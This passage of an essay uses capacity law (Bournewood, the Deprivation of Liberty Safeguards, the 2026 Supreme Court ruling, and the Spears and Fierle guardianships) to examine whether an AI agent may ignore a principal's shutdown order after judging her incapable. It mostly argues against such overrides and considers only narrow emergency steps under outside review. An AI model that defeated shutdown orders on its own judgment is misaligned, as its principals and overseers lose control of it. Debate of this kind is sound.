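The 26 per cent figure comes from *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (2011), a review of 43 studies of patients without severe mental illness. Clinicians recognised only 42 per cent of the patients who lacked capacity. Appelbaum cites a study of 302 medical inpatients in which up to 48 per cent were incompetent, and their doctors had noticed only about a quarter of these.

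*Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity* (Lepping, Stanly and Turner, 2015) combined 58 studies and found incapacity in 34 per cent of patients in medical settings and 45 per cent in psychiatric ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. A psychiatric diagnosis is therefore a poor substitute for assessing capacity, as C's case also suggests.

Some of these patients clearly lack capacity. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* describes 195 patients on acute medical wards, of whom 52 lacked capacity. Of those 52, 38 were unconscious, unable to communicate or too impaired to recall their name or date of birth. Among the other 157 patients, 14 lacked capacity, or 9 per cent. Unconscious patients cannot refuse treatment, so 9 per cent is a better guide than the overall rate to how often someone who refuses lacks capacity.

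Clinicians also judge some capable patients incapable. According to the 2011 review, they were 7.9 times as likely to make a finding of incapacity when a patient lacked capacity as when the patient had it. Combined with the 42 per cent detection rate, this implies that they were wrong about roughly 5 per cent of capable patients. Among 1,000 medical inpatients, they would make about 109 correct findings of incapacity and 39 wrong ones. Among 1,000 healthy older people, of whom only 2.8 per cent lacked capacity, clinicians with the same accuracy would make about 12 correct findings and 52 wrong ones. Most people who give orders to an AI are probably more like the second group, so an AI as accurate as these clinicians would usually be wrong when it judged a user incapable.

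Assessors also disagree with each other. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when assessors agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For five doctors who judged videotaped assessments without any set method, kappa was 0.14. In related work, giving doctors the legal criteria raised kappa to 0.46.

Assessors agree much more often when they use structured interviews. *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies, more than half of which used the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, an interview of about 20 minutes. Studies of this interview that reported kappa found values of at least 0.85. But assessors can agree on a patient's answers without knowing where to set the threshold for capacity. In one group of 215 inpatients,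 1.9 per cent lacked capacity by a strict cut-off on the interview and 34.9 per cent by Irish legal criteria.

AI systems have begun to attempt the same judgement. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) gave three chatbots summaries of 234 Turkish court cases and compared their answers with a medical board's recommendations. The best chatbot matched the board in 86 per cent of cases, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. Answering "guardianship for mental disorder" every time would have matched the board in 66 per cent. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But each summary already contained medical findings and, where available, cognitive test scores. An AI agent that receives a typed order to stop has none of this information,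 and a more capable model would lack it too.

### When a principal cannot decide

A principal's order can fail to express their own decision in several ways, and each calls for a different response. Intoxication is the closest to the medical cases, because drugs or alcohol can cause incapacity under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. But a drunk principal who can still understand and weigh what will happen if the AI stops has capacity for that decision.

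A person can understand a decision and still be coerced into it. Lord Donaldson's remark about serious decisions came from the case of T, a woman of normal intelligence with no mental illness. Under the influence of her mother, a Jehovah's Witness, she refused a blood transfusion in writing. The Court of Appeal held that the refusal did not bind her doctors. *The Right to Choose* calls the result morally justifiable but suggests that the court preferred paternalism to autonomy in a borderline case. An AI that suspected someone was forcing its principal to give an order would have a reason to contact the principal privately. It would also have to consider its own influence, since it may talk to the principal more than anyone else does.

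T may also not have known that she could die without a transfusion. The remedy for missing information is to provide it. If the woman negotiating with her bank does not know that the talks end tonight, the agent should tell her. Once she knows, the agent cannot treat her as uninformed merely because she has never lost a house. Mr G's argument about rehabilitation failed for the same reason.

Impersonation is a separate problem from incapacity. If a stranger sends the order, the principal has made no decision, just as a patient has not refused treatment if someone forged their signature. The agent needs to know who sent the message, and a password or phone call is more useful for that than any judgement about the sender's mental capacity.

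All four possibilities are real, and an agent could raise any of them when it received an order it thought harmful. Hospitals do something similar. Sandlin, Arze and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients*, note that emergency staff typically assess capacity formally only after a patient refuses recommended care or shows severe impairment, so a confused patient who agrees may attract no attention. The researchers built a screening system that uses vital signs, how patients arrived and what they complained of to flag patients before any disagreement. It flags at most 15 per cent of patients and leaves the rest to clinicians.

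A strange order can be evidence of incapacity. Delirious people probably give more self-destructive orders than others do, so an alarming order is a fair reason to ask questions. This is consistent with English law, under which a person does not lack capacity *merely* because their decision is unwise. But many alarming orders come from people who, like Ms B, know exactly what they are doing and care about different things. An agent that treated every order it judged harmful as a sign of incapacity would obey its principal only when it agreed with them, and the power to shut it down would be useless when the principal most needed it.

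One safeguard is for the agent to ask whether it would have had the same doubt if the woman had told it to carry on. If her typing is garbled, an instruction to keep negotiating is as suspect as an instruction to stop. If the agent demands proof of a sound mind only when she tells it to stop, it is reacting to what she decided, as Ms B's clinicians did. The agent could also use Appelbaum's questions, asking her what she thinks will happen to the house and why she wants the agent to stop. If she replies that she will probably lose the house but prefers that to having software run her affairs, she has shown that she understands, and the agent has no grounds left for doubting her.

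If her answer instead makes no sense, English law gives some support to an agent that keeps working, because Butler-Sloss said that doctors should care for a patient in the patient's best interests while others resolve a real doubt about capacity. She also said that doctors must resolve the doubt as soon as possible, bringing in outside experts if disagreement continues, and that hospitals must not let matters drift. An agent working alone has no colleague to ask and no deadline. Ms B's doctors had colleagues and lawyers, and she still waited a year from her first request and had to bring the case herself.

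## HL and the detention of people who cannot consent

HL, as the courts called him, was autistic, could not speak and had never been able to consent to medical treatment. Unlike Ms B, he could not argue with his doctors or hire a lawyer. In 1997 psychiatrists kept him in hospital for four and a half months because they believed it was best for him, although the couple he lived with wanted him home. His case raised the question of whether doctors may confine someone on their own judgement when he neither agrees nor refuses.

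### HL in Bournewood Hospital

HL lived in Bournewood Hospital, in Surrey, from the age of 13 until 1994, when the hospital discharged him on trial to paid carers, Mr and Mrs E. According to the House of Lords' judgment in *R v Bournewood Community and Mental Health Trust ex parte L* (1998), the couple and their children came to regard him as one of the family. On 22 July 1997, at a day centre, he began punching his own head and banging it against a wall. Staff could not reach Mr and Mrs E. A local doctor sedated him, an ambulance took him to Bournewood, and a psychiatrist there decided that he needed in-patient treatment.

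According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *H.L. v. the United Kingdom* (2004), the psychiatrist in charge, Dr M, had cared for HL since 1977. She considered detaining him under the Mental Health Act 1983. Detention under the Act would have required medical certificates and given him access to a tribunal. She decided against it because he was "quite compliant" and had not tried to run away. HL was instead admitted as an "informal patient", which means without any legal formality. Dr M later said she would certainly have detained him if he had resisted.

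She also discouraged Mr and Mrs E from visiting, in case HL thought he could go home with them. When they complained, she told them his stay had no time limit. A psychiatrist the couple had asked to assess HL agreed that he needed further assessment in hospital. In September a cousin went to court on HL's behalf.

The High Court rejected the claim, but on 29 October the Court of Appeal indicated that it would find the detention unlawful, and it later awarded HL £1. The hospital formally detained him, also on 29 October, which gave him the right to a tribunal. His lawyers then obtained a report from two independent psychiatrists, who concluded on 27 November that he did not need to be in hospital. He was home eight days later. The hospital's own team said he had settled enough to leave, but the timing suggests that the independent report contributed to his release.

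HL spent 99 days as an informal patient and 37 under formal detention. According to the Council of Europe's *H.L. v. the United Kingdom*, Mrs E remembered him as "unrecognisable" when she and her husband were finally able to visit.

### The doctrine of necessity

The hospital did not have HL's consent, and for those 99 days it had no power under the Mental Health Act. It relied on necessity, a doctrine English judges developed to excuse acts that would otherwise be wrongful, such as touching or confining someone without consent. The lawyers in HL's case all accepted two conditions from a 1990 case about sterilising a patient who could not consent. There must be a need to act when it is not practicable to communicate with the person affected, and the action must be one that a reasonable person would take in the affected person's best interests.

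The doctrine of necessity is easiest to defend in an emergency. Lord Goff, who gave the main judgment in the House of Lords, pointed to HL's ambulance journey. Ambulance crews often have to move people who are too ill or badly hurt to agree, and nobody thinks they should wait for permission. Judges had accepted as early as 1772 that necessity could justify confining people who were a danger to themselves or others.

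Unlike an emergency, HL's inability to consent was permanent, and the same two conditions that covered a short ambulance ride also covered his fourteen weeks on a ward. The Court of Appeal had held that hospitals could not use the doctrine where the Mental Health Act already provided a procedure, but the House of Lords unanimously disagreed. Three of the five judges thought the hospital had not detained HL, since the ward was unlocked and he had never tried to leave. Lord Nolan and Lord Steyn thought it had detained him, but that necessity justified the detention.

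Lord Steyn called the idea that HL was free to go "a fairy tale". Staff regularly sedated him, watched him continuously and would have stopped him from leaving. Lord Steyn thought the law required him to find for the hospital, but he regretted the result because the common law doctrine of necessity had none of the safeguards in the Mental Health Act.

There were respectable reasons for admitting compliant patients informally. Since the 1950s, government policy had been to spare them the stigma of formal detention. The daunting number of patients was another reason. The Mental Health Act Commission estimated that, on any one day, the Court of Appeal's ruling would add 22,000 detained patients to the existing 13,000 or so.

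### Why good intentions were not enough

In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that the United Kingdom had violated HL's right to liberty under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It did so even though it did not question the hospital staff's good faith, found enough evidence to justify admitting HL, and accepted that his disorder warranted confinement until his release in December.

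The judges first had to decide whether HL had lost his liberty. They gave little weight to the fact that he had never tried to leave, because staff completely controlled his care and movements and would not have let him go.

They then looked for rules that limited this control and found almost none. No rule settled who could propose an admission, for what reasons or on what medical evidence. Staff did not have to state whether they were admitting someone for assessment or for treatment. There was no time limit, nobody had to keep checking that the person still needed to be there, and the person had no representative to object for them. The staff had therefore taken full control of a vulnerable man "solely on the basis of their own clinical assessments". The judges said that procedures exist to protect people from misjudgements and lapses, which even well-meaning professionals can make.

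The government replied that HL could have challenged his detention in court afterwards. The judges held that a later review cannot replace rules about when to confine someone. The available review was also too weak, because English judges would have asked only whether the doctors' decision was unreasonable, not whether HL still had a disorder that justified detaining him.

A separate investigation by the Health Service Commissioner, an ombudsman, suggests that the staff did misjudge the case. Its independent assessors thought the admission had probably been unavoidable, but found it difficult to see why HL had not gone home the next day. They did not think any clinician had acted irresponsibly or maliciously, and they recommended strict time limits on future admissions. The Strasbourg judges gave the assessors' view limited weight, and found a violation even though they accepted the doctors'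 medical case.

### The Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards

Parliament responded with the Mental Health Act 2007, which added the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards to the Mental Capacity Act 2005. The safeguards came into force in 2009 and apply to adults in hospitals and care homes in England and Wales. In other settings, such as a person's own home, a court must authorise the confinement.

1. The hospital or care home asks the local authority to authorise the confinement. If it cannot wait, it may issue itself an urgent authorisation for up to seven days, but it must request a full one by the time it does so. The local authority can extend the urgent authorisation once, by up to another seven days.

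2. The local authority appoints at least two assessors. A doctor establishes whether the person has a mental disorder. A best interests assessor, often a social worker and never someone involved in the person's care, considers whether confinement is in the person's best interests, necessary to prevent harm to them and proportionate to that harm. The assessors also check the person's age and capacity, whether the Mental Health Act should apply instead, and whether the plan conflicts with an earlier refusal of treatment or a decision by the person's attorney or deputy.

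3. If every assessment supports the confinement, the local authority authorises it for up to twelve months and can attach conditions. If any assessment does not, it must refuse.

4. The local authority appoints a representative, usually a relative or friend, who stays in touch with the person and can demand a review.

5. The person or the representative can challenge the authorisation in the Court of Protection, with legal aid whatever their means.

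HL had none of this as an informal patient. Under the Safeguards, Dr M could still have admitted him on 22 July, but within days someone from outside the hospital would have had to ask why he could not live with Mr and Mrs E.

### Cheshire West and the backlog

The Safeguards apply only to a "deprivation of liberty", which the Act defines by reference to Article 5. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the Supreme Court considered three people with learning disabilities who seemed content in ordinary-looking placements. One of them, known as MIG, lived with a family. A majority held that all three were deprived of their liberty. Lady Hale took her "acid test" from HL's case: a person is deprived of liberty if others supervise and control them all the time and would not let them leave. It made no difference whether the person objected, how normal the home was or why the restrictions were there.

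The test was simple, and many people met it. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West in landmark deprivation of liberty ruling*, referrals in England rose 24-fold, from about 13,700 in the year before the judgment to 332,455 in 2023/24. More than 123,000 cases were waiting. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, estimated that full compliance would cost about £2.2 billion a year. The New Law Journal estimates that the law treated about 400,000 people a year in England and Wales as deprived of their liberty.

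A check gives little protection if it comes after a year's wait. HL himself was home in under five months. But the backlog supports hiring more assessors, or using a quicker procedure in simple cases, at least as much as it supports narrowing the test.

### The Supreme Court changes its mind

The challenge to *Cheshire West* came from Northern Ireland, where the health minister wanted to revise the official code of practice so that people who lacked capacity to decide where to live could still consent to confinement by showing that they were happy with it. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the Supreme Court whether the change would breach Article 5. On 2 June 2026 seven justices unanimously held that it would not, and overruled *Cheshire West*.

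The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) sets out two main changes. The first replaces the acid test with a multifactorial one, in which no single factor is decisive. Assessors must look at the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and at how staff impose them. They should also consider whether the person objects, how normal the placement is and what the restrictions are for. In a difficult case, they can compare the person's situation with imprisonment in a cell.

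The second change is that the court separated valid consent from legal capacity. A person may be unable to weigh up two care homes and still know whether they are happy in the one they live in. If they have a basic awareness of their living arrangements and can communicate how they feel about them, their acceptance can count as valid consent, in which case there is no deprivation of liberty. If there is serious doubt about what they feel, nobody should infer consent.

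The justices gave legal and practical reasons. The Strasbourg court had never adopted an acid test. As Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) explain in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, British public authorities cannot appeal to Strasbourg, so the court there would not have corrected an English test that was too generous to people in care. The justices also thought that the *Cheshire West* majority had stretched the meaning of detention because it wanted vulnerable people to have regular reviews and someone independent on their side. The justices pointed out that other laws also protect people in care.

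The justices then reconsidered two of the people in the 2014 case and concluded that neither had lost her liberty. MIG was happy with the family. MEG lived in a small NHS children's home, where she had outbursts and staff gave her tranquillisers and sometimes restrained her. But the justices thought that she liked living there and that the drugs had not stopped her from forming a view of her home. Under the new approach, a person who likes where she lives can therefore be tranquillised and sometimes restrained without being covered by the Safeguards.

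HL would probably still count as detained. Staff sedated him regularly, kept his carers away and would not let him go home to them. Kelly and colleagues note that, under the ruling, a person's compliance counts for less when they are taking medication that could suppress objections.

### The charities' objection

Three charities, Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, had argued against the change. They said that under Strasbourg case law, someone whom assessors had found unable to decide about a placement could not validly consent to it. They also stressed how hard it can be to tell what a person with severe disabilities wants. The justices acknowledged this difficulty but did not accept it as a reason to ignore everyone's feelings. They thought that respecting a person's dignity includes respecting the views that person can express.

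The charities called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. They said it removed independent checks, advocacy and automatic legal aid, and made abuse behind closed doors easier to miss.

The court's point about dignity is a good one, because it is insulting to tell a woman who likes her home that her opinion of it has no legal significance. But the charities have identified a practical problem. Under the acid test, a care home had to refer someone if it supervised them closely and would not let them leave, which are facts about the home's own conduct. Now its staff will often be the first to judge whether the resident is content, and if they conclude that she is, an outsider may never be asked to check. In 1997 Dr M swore that HL had accepted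 the change of surroundings very well and was not distressed, but when Mrs E saw him soon afterwards, she hardly recognised him.

The Department of Health and Social Care partly recognises this in its guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), published on 15 June, where it warns that compliance does not automatically mean consent. It tells staff to look for objections in conduct, such as trying to leave or pushing carers away, and to consider whether someone is keeping quiet out of fear or to avoid being a burden. Staff should refer doubtful cases to the local authority or the court. The department expects far fewer authorisations in the long term.

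Judges have begun to apply the new test, in rulings that mostly depend on their own facts and do not bind other courts, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post- AGNI case tracker* (2026). (AGNI is lawyers' shorthand for the June judgment.) Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) describes one ruling, in which Judge Burrows considered AR, a 25-year-old autistic man with a learning disability. AR lives under close supervision and will never be free to leave wherever he lives. The judge found that AR was not confined, largely because his condition would require the same restrictions anywhere. But the judge warned that comparisons with a prison cell could hide very restrictive care in places that have no bars on the windows and use homely language.

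A November case concerned AB, a 17-year-old with a severe learning disability who needed a caesarean. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026) reports that the judge distinguished between sedating AB to keep her calm in a strange place and sedating her to overcome an objection to surgery. The judge also refused to treat AB's lack of objection as a preference for the operation, because she understood very little of what it involved.

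### An AI that appoints itself guardian

An AI agent that ignored a shutdown order because it judged its principal incapable would be in much the same position as the staff at Bournewood. It would decide that she could not choose, choose for her, and decide when to reconsider. Most of the gaps the Strasbourg judges found would be there too. No rule would specify what evidence the agent needed or how long it could carry on, and nobody would represent the principal. The agent would also lack a court order, which even a guardian with sweeping powers has.

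A developer could not answer this objection by proving that its agent sincerely aimed at users' welfare. The objection applied to Dr M even though nobody doubted her good intentions, she had known HL for twenty years, and she had consulted her colleagues.

Someone independent has to examine many of an agent's overrides to find out whether it is accurate enough to make further checking pointless, as a defender might claim. They would have to judge whether the agent was right, not merely whether its decision was reasonable given what it believed. The review open to HL was weak because it was limited to the second question. Checking an agent properly could take a lot of people, since one with 100 million users that overrode one in a thousand of them each year would generate 100,000 cases, not far short of the English backlog.

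HL's case also bears on AI agents that have never disobeyed anyone. The Strasbourg judges held that HL was not free to leave, even though his ward was unlocked, because staff would have stopped him if he had tried. Similarly, if an agent would defeat any shutdown order that it thought harmful, its principal has already lost control of it, even if she has never given such an order and the agent has obeyed her for years.

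The 2026 ruling, which may seem more favourable to the agent, lets carers restrict some people without authorisation, but mainly those who accept their situation. If a person who lacks capacity objects to confinement, the carers will usually need authorisation. By analogy, if the woman negotiating with her bank is too feverish to weigh the loss of her house, her order to stop is still a reason to bring in someone else. If the agent had spent an hour soothing her until she stopped asking, it could not safely rely on her silence, just as the justices were wary of compliance that sedatives might have produced.

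### How far the emergency exception reaches

Emergencies are the best human precedent for an AI that acts without prior permission. Everyone who examined HL's case accepted that somebody had to act on 22 July, and those who did were right not to wait for a judge. If an AI agent were monitoring a patient's insulin pump and received a garbled order to stop while her blood sugar was falling dangerously, it would be hard to object if the agent called an ambulance and kept the pump safe until the crew arrived.

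English law now attaches conditions to this freedom. A hospital can give itself an urgent authorisation, but it soon expires, and the hospital must ask the local authority for a full one. Under section 4B of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, staff may confine someone to give life-sustaining treatment, or to prevent a serious deterioration in their condition, while seeking a court's decision. In both cases, those who act first must also seek a decision from an outside body that can stop them.

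An AI could follow the same rule. It would take the smallest step that prevented the harm, immediately alert a person with the power to shut it down, and stop when that person told it to or when a fixed period ended. Somebody else would have to set the period and be able to enforce it, because an AI that could extend the period itself would have the open-ended control that Dr M had. If the principal is the only person who can shut the AI down, the AI has nobody to report to, and this precedent does not cover that case.

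The agent dealing with the bank has a weaker case than the one with the insulin pump, because it is protecting a house rather than a life. An older branch of necessity does protect property. A ship's captain may sell a rotting cargo to save what it is worth, but only if he cannot get instructions from the owner. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company sold a trader's tomatoes because a strike had delayed them and they were going bad. The trader won damages because the company could have asked him first. The woman's agent does not need to ask, since she has just told it to stop. It has its instructions and merely disagrees with them, unless it has good reason to think that the message is not hers or that she cannot understand what she is doing.

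## Britney Spears and Rebecca Fierle's wards: guardians under court supervision

Dr M admitted HL without asking anyone outside the hospital. In the United States, by contrast, only a court can appoint a guardian, and the court must then check how the guardian uses the power. These checks sometimes fail badly. The singer Britney Spears spent more than thirteen years under a conservatorship while she recorded albums and toured. Steven Stryker, a Navy veteran in Florida, died in 2019 after his guardian, Rebecca Fierle, refused to lift an order against resuscitating him.

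### How a court makes a guardian

Guardianship law varies by state. The Uniform Law Commission's 2017 model act is the best guide to how the process should work. The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2023), a bill to adopt the model act, contains the act's text with some local changes. Under the act, a guardian decides personal matters, such as medical treatment and where to live, while a conservator manages money and property. California, where Spears lived, uses "conservator" for both.

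Suppose the brother of the woman negotiating with her bank thinks she can no longer manage her money. He would petition the court for a conservator, explaining why she needs one, which less restrictive arrangements he has considered and why they would not be enough. He must also name her close relatives, anyone who holds her power of attorney and anyone who has regularly helped her with decisions in the past six months. All of them receive notice of the hearing, so the judge may hear from someone who disagrees with the brother.

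The woman must get her own copy, with a notice explaining her rights in plain language and large type. The judge cannot grant the petition without this, and the woman cannot waive it. The court normally sends an examiner to interview her, find out what she wants and look for less drastic solutions. It appoints a lawyer for her if she asks for one, if the examiner recommends it or if the judge thinks she needs one. The lawyer must argue for what she wants, as far as anyone can find that out, even if the lawyer thinks it unwise. The judge can also order an evaluation by a doctor, psychologist or social worker who has no stake in the result.

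At the hearing she can call witnesses, cross-examine the examiner and demand a jury. Her brother needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. He must show that she cannot manage her property because of a limitation in her ability to take in information or make decisions, even with help. He must also show that she needs a conservator to avoid harm or serious losses, and that nothing less restrictive would work.

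Even then, the judge may grant only the powers that her limitations make necessary. The judge can instead authorise a single transaction, such as the sale of a house, and leave everything else to her. People under guardianship keep the right to vote and to marry unless the judge makes specific findings against them. Kohn and English (2022), in *Protective Orders and Limited Guardianships*, describe how the act discourages full guardianship, which they think courts still use too much.

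Guardians and conservators must use substituted judgment unless the result would unreasonably harm the person or nobody can work out what the person would have chosen. In those cases, they must act in the person's best interests. The Kansas Judicial Council's *Proposed Legislation to enact the Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction* (2024) describes this as a move away from a best-interests standard. But the exception for harm is wide. A conservator who thought losing a house was unreasonable harm could save it even if the person under conservatorship would have let it go.

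A conservator must usually post a bond, a form of insurance that covers the property if the conservator steals or mismanages it. Within 60 days the conservator must file a sworn inventory and a plan. Guardians also file a plan, and at least once a year they report on the ward's condition, their visits to the ward, what they have done and whether the guardianship is still needed. The court must review every report annually and approve the guardian's fees.

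The ward, or anyone interested in the ward's welfare, can ask the judge to remove a guardian. A letter is enough to require a hearing if it gives good reason for concern. To get their rights back, wards need only produce enough evidence to make a case for ending the guardianship. The judge must then end it unless someone proves that it is still necessary.

The talks break off tonight, so the brother may not have time for any of this. Once he has filed his petition, he can ask for an emergency conservator. The judge must find that the appointment will probably prevent substantial and irreparable harm to her property, that nobody else has the authority and willingness to act, and that there is reason to think she qualifies for a conservator. The court gives her a lawyer immediately. If even a quick hearing would come too late, the judge can make the appointment first, but she must get notice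 within 48 hours and a hearing within five days. The emergency powers last 60 days at most, and the court can extend them only once. This emergency appointment is the closest legal equivalent to the AI agent ignoring her shutdown order to save her house, and even her brother would have to persuade a judge before getting it.

### Thirteen years of Spears's conservatorship

In early 2008 doctors twice held Spears, who was 26, under California's law on involuntary psychiatric detention. Her father, Jamie Spears, then petitioned for a temporary conservatorship. According to iHeart's *Judge Makes Final Ruling In Britney Spears' Conservatorship Case* (2021), he claimed in court documents that she had a "dementia-related illness". The court put him in charge of her personal life and had him manage her money with a co-conservator. It made the arrangement permanent later that year.

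Spears's two psychiatric emergencies in a month were a fair reason for an emergency order but a poor one for thirteen years of control, especially since she was soon working at the top of her profession. She released an album before the end of 2008, toured the world with it in 2009 and performed a Las Vegas residency from 2013 to 2017.

Spears's success as a singer during the conservatorship casts doubt on whether she needed a conservator, though it does not prove that she had capacity to manage her fortune, because singing is a different skill. Plenty of stars who are bad with money hire a business manager, whom they can dismiss. Under the uniform act, her father would have had to show that such an arrangement would not work. Supporters of the conservatorship could also use her success as a reason to keep it, by crediting it for her recovery. If she had relapsed, they could have said that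 she still needed it.

Spears's estate paid for all this. The New York Times reported in 2021 that her father received about $16,000 a month and that her court-appointed lawyer had earned about $3 million since 2008. The estate also paid her father's lawyers, including when they opposed her. Cooke (2021) points out in *Britney Spears’ conservatorship terminated* that once the conservatorship ended, she no longer had to pay a team of professionals and lawyers to manage her affairs. They may all have sincerely believed that she needed them, but the court relied on them to find out whether she did, and most of them would lose income if it found that she didn't.

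Spears had tried to hire her own lawyer at the start of the conservatorship. The court, relying on a medical report, decided that she lacked the capacity to choose one and appointed Samuel Ingham, who represented her until 2021. Because of that finding, she could not have the lawyer she wanted to contest it. A finding of incapacity had put Ms B in a similar position.

In June 2021 Spears told Judge Brenda Penny that the people in charge of her had made her perform against her will and put her on lithium. She said they would not let her have a contraceptive device removed, although she wanted another baby. She also said she had not known she could ask the court to end the conservatorship. To prevent this, the uniform act requires the court to send every ward a statement of their rights within 30 days, including the right to ask for an end to the arrangement. According to WNYC's *Britney Spears'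 conservatorship has finally ended*, she said she had hidden her true feelings for most of those years, so it would have been a mistake to take her silence for consent, as Dr M did with HL.

In July, Judge Penny let Spears hire her own lawyer, Mathew Rosengart. In September she suspended Spears's father, and an accountant took over the estate. On 12 November she ended the conservatorship without asking for a new psychiatric evaluation. DW's *US judge ends Britney Spears conservatorship* (2021) reports that neither Spears's parents nor the people managing the arrangement objected. Penny called the conservatorship "no longer required", but nobody established when it had stopped being required, although the court had the power to ask that every year.

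### Fierle and the orders not to resuscitate

Stryker, who was 75 when he died, had a chronic condition that made it hard for him to swallow. In August 2018 he was a patient at Florida Hospital Orlando (now AdventHealth Orlando). The hospital asked the court to appoint an emergency guardian, saying he could not make safe decisions about his care or manage his finances, and recommended Fierle.

The hospital said in its petition that nobody knew where his daughter was. According to Spectrum News' *Guardian removed from 100 seniors' care after death* (2019), her contact details were in his advance directive, which the hospital had on file, and investigators later found her with a quick Google search. Judge Janet Thorpe took almost a month to approve the supposedly urgent request, which was ample time to find the daughter, but the court had only the hospital's word that she could not be found.

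The Orlando Sentinel's *Man died after Orlando legal guardian filed 'do not resuscitate' order* (2019) describes what investigators found. Fierle placed a do-not-resuscitate order on Stryker, which told staff not to try to revive him if his heart or breathing stopped. She told his daughter and the investigators that the issue was quality of life rather than quantity. She also claimed he had agreed to the order. His daughter, a friend and a psychiatrist all contradicted her.

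The psychiatrist, Kirtikumar Pandya, examined Stryker at St. Joseph's Hospital in Tampa and thought that he could not make every decision but could decide that he wanted to live. Pandya asked the hospital to cancel the do-not-resuscitate order and hold an ethics meeting. The participants concluded that Fierle had the authority to decide because a court had appointed her, so the order stayed in place. On 9 May 2019 Stryker's daughter complained to the court. Stryker died four days later, and staff did not try to save him because of the order.

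The ethics meeting is the most troubling part of the story. Pandya had correctly treated capacity as specific to a decision, but his colleagues treated Fierle's appointment as settling the matter instead of acting on his finding. Bioethics Today's *An American Horror Story* notes that in most states patients can withdraw such an order themselves, whatever their mental state. Stryker had also given his friend Linda Lanier a power of attorney in case he became incapacitated. Under the uniform act, her decisions about his health care would normally have taken precedence over the guardian's. The court's approval of Fierle was supposed to protect Stryker, but it gave the hospital a reason to stop listening to him. An official licence for AI systems to override people could similarly discourage others from questioning those systems.

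Fierle told investigators that she regularly filed these orders for her wards. She had not asked the court's permission, so nobody knew how many she had filed. State officials said she had 450 guardianships in 16 counties, according to KSL's *Embattled Florida guardian gives up hundreds of ward cases*. Under the uniform act, guardians should know their wards personally and visit them regularly. Visiting each of 450 people just once a year would mean nearly two visits every working day.

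Fierle also had income that she did not report to the court. Spectrum News' *AdventHealth improperly paid guardian Rebecca Fierle nearly $4M* (2019) reports that the hospital group paid her that sum over several years, including more than $1 million for patients who never became her wards. WKMG's *Audit finds missteps in Orange County Clerk of Courts handling* (2021) describes a later audit, which found that the county's court clerks had failed to tell judges about unauthorised fees and that documents from guardians were missing. The paperwork was meant largely to reveal conflicts of interest like Fierle's, but it depended on guardians to report honestly and on clerks to notice when they did not.

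In July 2019 Thorpe found that Fierle had "abused her powers" and moved to take her off 98 cases at once. Fierle resigned as a professional guardian later that month. Prosecutors charged her with aggravated abuse and neglect, and in 2022 a jury could not agree on a verdict. According to ABC Action News' *Former guardian Rebecca Fierle sentenced to 4 years probation*, she then pleaded no contest to neglect, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. The sentencing judge called her conduct wrong but gave her four years of probation instead of prison. During that time, she could not take any job working closely with people in need of assistance.

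### Missing data and recent reforms

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public spending and programmes for Congress, concluded in *Elder Abuse* (2016) that the national extent of abuse by guardians was unknown. Court officials in the six states it contacted could not give exact numbers of guardians for older adults, let alone of abusive ones. One of the officials whose alliance investigated Fierle told the Orlando Sentinel that most guardians act in their wards' best interests, which may be true but cannot be proved without such figures.

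FEDweek's *Retirement & Financial Planning Report* cites an earlier GAO review of 20 cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million, an average of $270,000 per case. Because these were all cases of known abuse, they cannot show how often abuse happens. Without that information, neither critics nor defenders of guardianship can show whether Fierle was typical or whether annual reports and reviews usually work. AI developers could avoid this problem more easily than courts because software can log every override automatically, though someone independent would still have to read the logs.

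Stryker's death led Florida to change its law in 2020. According to the Florida Senate's summary, *CS/CS/SB 994*, a guardian now needs court approval to obtain a do-not-resuscitate order for a ward, and the court must hear urgent requests within 72 hours. Judges must also ask about conflicts of interest when they appoint a guardian. In Kansas, a committee of the Judicial Council recommended a similar 72-hour hearing, with a lawyer for the ward, before a guardian can withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. The state's version of the uniform act, described in the Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction Act* (2025), took effect in January 2026. These hearings show that external review can be compatible with a short deadline, even when a life is at stake.

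Progress on lawyers for wards has been mixed. Idaho passed a guardianship law in March 2026 that will require court-appointed lawyers to follow the wishes of adults facing guardianship. Colorado considered giving every such adult a lawyer even without a request, but legislators removed that provision and passed a bill of rights for wards instead, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Guardianship bill gutted of provisions that would’ve strengthened the right to counsel* (2026). A person must therefore still request a lawyer to be sure of getting one, which someone like HL, who could not speak, could not do.

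The Chicago Tribune (2026) reported that Illinois lawmakers had approved extra oversight of hospitals and others who request guardianship for adults they have no personal relationship with. The same year, the American Bar Association revised its model rule for lawyers whose clients have difficulty making decisions, partly to steer those lawyers towards alternatives to guardianship. A campaigner quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ABA, State Bars Urging Attorneys to Pivot From Guardianships* (2026) doubted that the revision would do much while guardianship remained "increasingly profitable" for lawyers. A federal bill introduced in the Senate in March 2026 would set national standards and guarantee wards a lawyer.

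### The case against guardianship itself

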